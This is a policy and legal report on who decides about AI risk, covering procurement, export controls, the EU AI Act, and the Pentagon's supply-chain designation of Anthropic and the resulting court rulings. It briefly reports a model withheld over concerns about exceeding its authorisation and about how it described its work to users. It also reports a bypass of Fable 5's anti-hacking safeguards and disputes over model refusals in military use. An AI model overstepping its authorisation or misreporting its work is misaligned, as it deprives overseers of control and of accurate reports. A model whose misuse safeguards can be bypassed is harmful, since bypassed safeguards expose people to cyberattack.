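# Who decides on AI risk: how national regimes place authority in procurement, state control, risk-tier law and existing law

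## What authority over AI risk is and the four places it can sit

Governing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) includes settling who may restrict or withhold a new AI model that looks dangerous. (A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT.) In the United States alone, a government department made this decision in one case in 2026 and a developer made it in another. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut foreign nationals off from its new model Fable 5. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. It restored access nineteen days after the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back a new model because of its own test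 results.

### Five powers

Decision-making authority over AI risk is the recognised power to make decisions of this kind, and it divides into five powers. The first is to set the limit by deciding how much danger, or which capability, is too much. The second is to classify a system by deciding whether it is over that limit. The third is to stop a release or withdraw a model already on the market. The fourth is to punish whoever breaks the rules. The fifth is to review such a decision and possibly overturn it.

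One body need not hold all five. In the United States, for example, Congress wrote the test that a new drug must be safe and effective. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a particular drug passes and keeps it off the market if it fails. Prosecutors can charge a company that sells it anyway, and a court can set aside the agency's decision.

A bill that Anthropic was promoting in October 2026 would divide the powers over AI about as finely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, Congress would set the limit at a risk of $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or injured. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a developer's loss of control over its model. An outside evaluator, whom the developer might pay, would examine the models and report any such danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department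 would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. The bill is only a proposal, but it shows that "the government decides" can mean several bodies acting in sequence, each able to delay the next.

When a power applies also matters. Prior control takes effect before a system is released. Its strictest form is approval regulation, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defines as a licensing and certification scheme that clears a product for development, production and marketing. The paper's models are the American regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power. After-the-fact control begins only once harm or a breach has occurred, as when an injured person sues.

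Much AI law is classed as risk regulation, but that term does not specify who can stop which activities. *The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) contrasts risk regulation with bans, which aim to prevent any harm, and with liability, which compensates people afterwards. Risk regulation accepts some danger in return for a benefit and tries to reduce that danger as the technology develops. It can involve a central licensing office, or companies assessing themselves with hardly any supervision.

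### The four places

Public authority over AI risk sits mainly in four places: procurement rules, direct state control, risk-tier statutes and existing law. They differ in what gives them force, whom they cover and when they apply.

Procurement rules are the conditions a government attaches to the AI it buys. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) describes them as a way to make public expectations a condition of selling to the state. They bind by contract, and a company that refuses them loses the sale, so a developer that sells only to the public can ignore them. Officials can apply them before the government starts using a system and can end the contract later, but neither step keeps the same model from other customers. A large enough buyer may still have influence well beyond its own purchases, because a developer may prefer to maintain one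 version for everyone.

Under direct state control, officials must approve, register or license a service or a transfer of technology, or they can order it stopped by administrative decision. No judge has to agree first. The decision applies to anyone who offers the service or moves the technology within the state's jurisdiction, whether or not they sell to the government. It can come before release, as registration and licensing do, or afterwards, as the Fable 5 order did. *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, argued that this order had in effect created a licensing regime with no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what is too dangerous (Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). In terms of the five powers, officials used the power to stop a release without anyone having publicly set a limit, so a developer in that position can find out what the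 limit is only by crossing it.

A risk-tier statute sorts AI systems or models into classes of risk and attaches duties to each class. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, whose top tier is banned practices. Such a statute is backed by legal penalties and applies to every company whose product falls into a class that carries duties. Companies must meet many of those duties before release, so on paper this is prior control. In practice it often depends on self-classification, in which the company first decides which class its system is in. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are building one. Their duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

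Existing law means consumer, privacy, product, financial and criminal law that was not written for AI. Authority stays with the bodies that already enforce it, and they can act against anyone whose conduct it covers, including a business that merely uses AI. They mostly act after the fact, except in fields such as medical devices, where a product may need approval before sale whether or not it contains AI. They can still take a well-known AI product off a national market. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, which had no special mandate over AI, banned ChatGPT under the EU's general privacy law because of how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) reports that the service returned once OpenAI had added disclosures.

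### The developer as default decider

Where no public body holds a power over AI risk, the developer holds it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it against a standard it had set itself. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), the problems concerned whether the model stayed within its authorisation and how it told users about the work it had done. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while AFP wrote that OpenAI would not release the model.

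Developers write such decisions into their own procedures. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has senior leadership review the evidence on safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision". In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) similarly reads Anthropic's policy as resting on the company's own thresholds, risk reports and executive review, with outside review in some cases. Wang accepts strong authority for developers over the release of the most capable models, but objects to their keeping it once a bank or a hospital is using the model. The developer then knows the model best but bears few of the consequences of a particular action. Wang would give the final say over that action to the organisation that authorises it, so authority would remain private but move to a different company.

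Developers also don't share one limit on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies making their criteria for accepting risk consistent enough for outsiders to compare as an unsolved problem. The public can't rule out that a model one company holds back would meet another company's criteria.

Voluntary agreements don't change who decides on AI risk. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it gives the government no new power to fine a company or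 block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'*. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, it is also unclear which agency would judge whether a company had kept its word, and by what threshold.

Such a public promise may become legally enforceable through consumer law, which the Federal Trade Commission applies, as Londono (2026) points out in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The power to punish a breach would then sit in existing law, but the companies would still choose their own auditors and make their own release decisions. Government testing by consent has a similar limit. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, but no statute obliges the developers to take part, as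 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

Some developers say they do not want this much discretion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that frontier models should undergo mandatory testing, as airplanes do, and that the government should have legal authority to block or reverse the release of those that fail (Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Few states seem ready to take over that power. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on an indicator that combines risk mitigation, limits on permissions and control over deployment. The indicator covers more than the power to stop a release, so it gives only a rough idea of how often the default applies.

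### Models, systems and computing thresholds

Laws attach their limits to different things. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents and found no clear, consistent line between an AI model and an AI system. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system that contained the model GPT-3.5.

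The distinction between a model and an application built on it can decide who is responsible for a harm. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that the components they had added had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, by contrast, the authority's order restricted the service but may have left the disputed data embedded in the model.

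General-purpose and frontier models attract special attention. The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and go into many different systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The World Internet Conference defines the frontier by capability alone, with no fixed figure, but legislators have tended to want a number they can check, usually the amount of computation used in training. This is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

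European guidelines identify a general-purpose model by its use of 10^23 FLOP and its ability to generate language or turn text into images or video, as The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* explains. The AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations, poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could significantly affect the whole EU market. The Commission may also designate models as posing systemic risk, according to the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). In the United States, an executive order that has since been revoked required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP.

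Training computation serves as a proxy for capability because the two tend to rise together and computation is easy to measure, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) explains. It is a poor proxy because capability also depends on what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design but perhaps only 10^24 in another that uses more computation on each answer. The second model would fall below the European threshold despite having the same ability.

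A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, though the threshold was meant for a handful of exceptional models. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating it, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes avoiding this problem by regulating large developers as companies, with a trigger that does not depend on the properties of each model.

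How a law classifies models also shifts power between regulators and developers. If the law relies only on a numerical threshold, classification is close to arithmetic, but the developer does the calculation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism for verifying reported figures in the EU, the United States or Britain. If a regulator may also designate models on other grounds, such as how autonomously they act, officials gain discretion and developers lose some certainty about how their models will be classified.

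### Mixed regimes and the questions that separate them

Every state divides authority over AI risk among the four places. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore compare national AI policies as portfolios, and they warn that the instruments in a portfolio are not interchangeable. A statute can create a duty but leave the details of how it works to later rules, while a voluntary guide can be more detailed but carry no penalty. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but it has procurement rules, agencies with older powers and binding state laws, and in June 2026 it also used an export order. The European Union has the AI Act and also the privacy law that Italy used against ChatGPT. A label such as "the Chinese model" describes where the binding decision is usually made, even though some authority sits in the other three places.

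The answers to five questions show who makes that decision in any given country. If the answer to any of them is that no public body holds the power, the developer holds it.

1. Who sets the limit, and can they change it without passing a new law?
2. Who first decides whether a given system is over the limit, the company or an official, and whose tests count as evidence?
3. Who can stop a release, and does that power exist before launch, after it or both?
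4. Who can punish a breach, with what penalty, and which companies are out of reach?
5. Who can overturn these decisions, and does the decider have to give reasons that a court or the public can examine?

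## Procurement rules in the United States and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has no comprehensive AI statute and has put much of its written AI policy into the terms on which federal agencies buy AI. The White House can change those terms by memorandum, without a vote in Congress, and agencies must follow them.

### Buying rules as AI policy

The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025, one of which, M-25-21, covers how agencies use it. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before relying on it, assess its likely impact, and arrange for monitoring, human oversight and appeals. If it can't meet a requirement, it must stop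 using the system unless its chief AI officer waives that requirement in writing. The agency that wants to use a system therefore also decides whether it is high-impact and whether to grant a waiver.

M-25-22 covers purchases and requires agencies to write contracts that stop a vendor from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and that let the agency change suppliers. Both memoranda exempt national security systems, so the Pentagon had to write its own terms for the military uses it later fought over with Anthropic.

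In December 2025 the budget office added conditions on model outputs. Its memorandum M-26-04 implements a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" and applies two principles to the language models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that its developer should not build partisan judgments into its answers. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report bad outputs. The executive order also directed agencies to write contracts that make vendors pay for removing their models if they break the principles.

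The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for other agencies, put a draft AI clause out for comment in March 2026. The clause would give the government a licence to use a vendor's AI for any lawful purpose and bar the system from refusing a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Anthropic had just refused the same demand from the military, and the clause would have extended it to civilian agencies. The clause would bind a vendor only once it was written into a contract.

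Buyers also need evidence about what they are buying. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models by agreement with their developers, agreed to evaluate models for federal purchase. Agencies can use its results, but they still decide which models to buy.

California uses its purchasing in a similar way. Under guidelines that followed a 2023 order by Governor Gavin Newsom, vendors disclose the generative AI in their products, and an agency's chief information officer assesses the risk before the agency buys them. In March 2026 Newsom ordered officials to develop certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also provides for the state to review federal supply-chain designations itself, so a company the Pentagon excludes may still be able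 to sell to California.

### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

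The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under a usage policy looser than the commercial one. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself selects a target and launches the strike. These limits were contractual promises, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

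In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all of the department's contracts for AI services. The requirement was unusual because it limited how cautious a supplier could be.

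Anthropic gave a different reason for each refusal. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It objected to domestic surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out.

A military operation made the disagreement more urgent. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that in a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to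 that use. Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or be designated a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

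### The announcements and the removal order

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Civilian agencies, including GSA and the government's personnel office, began cutting off access the same day.

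The department put its reasons in writing afterwards. Michael set out the risk in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to extend the prohibition to defence contractors' work for the department. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

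Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

### A private veto or a punished opinion

The government's case starts from the premise that the president and the officials he appoints, rather than a software supplier, are accountable for how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

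The argument is also practical, because a commander has to know before an operation that the software will do what it is asked to do. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and nobody can fully inspect how a model of this kind reaches its answers. According to the federal appeals court in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), government users had met refusals more than once. The middle of an operation would be a bad time to discover another refusal and argue over permission. Ending the department's own contract would not solve the problem, because contractors could still build Claude into the systems they deliver.

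In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic argues that Hegseth used a law against sabotage to punish the company for its public statements and negotiating position. It does not dispute that the department may choose its suppliers and terms. The Senate report on the 2018 law discussed Kaspersky, a Russian software firm with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic had hidden nothing, and the department had worked under Anthropic's limits for about a year. The brief argues that a real saboteur would have accepted the department's terms without objection and then secretly subverted its systems.

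The company also denies that it ever held a veto. Once Claude is running on classified systems, Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see what it is doing, and the government tests every new model before approving it. The department could have ended the contract for convenience, negotiated Anthropic's removal from other firms' contracts or started debarment proceedings, in which a company gets notice and a chance to respond. As evidence of motive, the brief cites a post in which Hegseth attacked the company's "ideology" and accused it of "betrayal".

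Both sides accept that the department could stop buying Claude. They disagree about whether a limit that a supplier openly declares is a security risk, and whether officials may exclude the supplier from other companies' defence work because of it.

### Two statutes with different wording

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases. An early analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that no court had yet interpreted either law and that officials were not known to have designated a domestic company under either one.

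| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A power for the defence secretary that grew out of a 2010 Senate report on attacks through the technology supply chain | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, open to other agency heads as well |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | To sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | To sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
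| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the company | None | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency head may postpone for an urgent national security interest |
| Result for Anthropic | A California district court set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

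### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case without a trial and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and she held that a company enforcing contract terms in good faith is not one. By then the government had also backed away from the central claim in Michael's memorandum, that Anthropic could access Claude through a backdoor. It conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model.

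The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models because the company had grown hostile in the press. Lin found that designating the company on this ground punished its speech and violated the First Amendment. She also found that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled the company to a hearing before the designation.

Lin's strongest evidence was the government's own conduct. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it hard to reconcile a real fear of sabotage with the threat to declare Anthropic essential to national security, the contract talks after the designation, or the later work on Mythos. The department's papers did not describe what less intrusive measures it had considered. Lin also held that Congress had never given Hegseth the power to bar defence contractors from all business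 with Anthropic.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal. A later update in the National Law Review described the resulting injunction as permanent and reported no further action in the case.

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation separately because Congress sends such cases straight to the D.C. Circuit. In April, a panel refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

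The September decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in Section 4713. The section covers the risk that a person will sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the last phrase takes its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, instead gave the verb a neutral dictionary meaning. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority's definition as "arrange, operate, or control".

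Under that definition, the majority reasoned, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to decline certain tasks, because this controls how the product functions. The majority called this manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk. Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but he read the statute as covering what a supplier does, regardless of its reasons. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block functions that officials considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Associated Press, 2026).

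This reading also made the argument about hidden access unnecessary. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also relied on past refusals. The refusals the government raised most often in California came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Those refusals are therefore weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in a military operation.

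The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. The department had skipped the notice that section 4713 normally requires, but the judges considered the error harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. They accepted that he could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each system that used Claude. They doubted that the label had done the company special damage, since its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion after the exclusion. On free speech, they found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, since the department had kept pursuing a deal through years of the company's public advocacy.

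Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate", in light of the words around it, as covering only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even a lawful one applied in good faith. Commentary in the National Law Review gives examples from ordinary business. A software firm that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and a firm that sends out updates could "manipulate" its own product.

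Henderson's reading better explains the list as a whole. If every deliberate change to how a product works is manipulation, Congress had little reason to write "maliciously" a few words earlier. The majority can reply that Congress chose "any person" in 2018 even though it had an older law about adversaries to draw on. It can also reply that a model that refuses an order fails the soldier in the same way whatever its developer intended.

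The two rulings are only partly consistent. The D.C. Circuit distinguished section 3252 as a narrower law and acknowledged that the California court had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's side. This reconciles the courts' readings of the statutes but not their findings about the government's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that both cases rest on the same operative facts and record, from which the California court found retaliation for speech and the D.C. Circuit found a disagreement over a contract.

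On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or by the full court (en banc). It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described the threats it had in mind. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion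 under section 4713 stays in force, despite Anthropic's win in California, unless the full court rehears the case and rules for the company.

### How far a buyer's decision reaches

The Pentagon held most of the powers over AI risk in its own purchases. Hegseth set the limit by memorandum, decided that Anthropic did not comply with it and ordered the company's removal. The courts could review his decisions, but the D.C. Circuit gave him wide discretion. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had already questioned whether judges could second-guess such a decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

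The exclusion reaches other companies through a standard contract clause, which forbids contractors to provide or use the excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". According to Mondaq, a contractor has no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer directs it to in writing. It is unclear whether the clause covers a defence firm that runs its payroll on software built with Claude, or one whose engineers use a general office tool that contains it. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. A rule about government work can therefore change what a company does in its private business, even though Lin struck down Hegseth's attempt to forbid that business outright.

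The Pentagon's decision had no legal force beyond those contracts. Banks, hospitals and members of the public could keep using Claude, and the designation did not stop Anthropic from releasing new models. The "any lawful use" rule did not apply to developers without defence contracts. Anthropic kept Claude Gov separate from its commercial models, so even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, the public version might not have changed.

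Procurement can loosen limits on AI as well as impose them. M-25-21 requires tests and human oversight before an agency relies on a high-impact system, but the Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove limits that Anthropic had set for itself. The Pentagon never claimed that Claude was too dangerous for the public. In June 2026, when the administration wanted to restrict a model that private customers were already using, it used an export order instead.

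## Executive power in the United States and the June 2026 export order

No US law requires a licence to release an AI model. But under export control law, the Commerce Department decides which technology may go to foreigners, and it can apply that law to a single company without warning. It did this to Anthropic in June 2026, three days after the company launched its newest models.

### From launch to shutdown and back

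Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release of such a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped to probe the new safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

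Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in any country. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide, including for Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

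The two sides give different accounts of the days before the letter. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including some from competitors, matched Fable 5's results in the company's tests. The order came with no public evidence, so outsiders had little beyond the account of Anthropic, which wanted the model restored.

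On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Commerce ended the order on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had added a filter that, by its own figures, stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Sacks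 had written at the start that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release, InfoQ (2026) reported. The order therefore gave officials leverage to obtain commitments that they had no statutory power to require.

### The legal route from exports to a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes American controls on "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily the bureau publishes a rule that adds a type of item to a control list, and companies must then apply for a licence to send that item to certain countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote such a rule for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Commerce announced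 in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so no listing covered Anthropic's models when they came out.

The bureau can require a licence without a listing by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement takes effect when the letter arrives, and the bureau does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The requirement isn't formally a ban, because the company can apply for a licence, but the transaction is illegal until officials grant one.

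The letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two powers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies them as section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act and section 744.22(b) of the regulations. The first allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

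The order covered foreigners living in the United States through the "deemed export" rule. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. A letter about exports could therefore bar a French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office from working on the model.

All of this assumes that someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer has received an export.

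### Whether remote use is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the order at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. The government's case is strongest for controlling the weights, because anyone who has a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers and sends users only answers, so a control on weights would affect hardly anyone except its foreign employees.

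The government could also argue that some of the answers are themselves exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and such items can include equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. To block every answer on this basis, including help with homework, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about how reliable the filters were.

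The government could also point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by questioning it, giving that laboratory access resembles transferring technology. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence might use them.

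The case against the order depends on the meaning of "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay answers the point about distillation by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

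Commerce's past practice supports this reading. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. House members would have had little reason to vote for the bill if Commerce already had that power.

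The order was also much wider than section 744.22, one of the rules it cited, which concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries. The order applied equally to civilians and military officers, in countries such as Norway as well as China. It did not name the military uses that Commerce feared or the controlled items that the models would help someone develop.

The objections to treating access as an export are the most damaging. Commerce could have defended a control on model weights more easily, but that would have left the public version of Fable running. A control on dangerous answers would have required the department to specify which answers it meant. To stop all use by foreigners, the department had to adopt a meaning of "release" that contradicts its own guidance.

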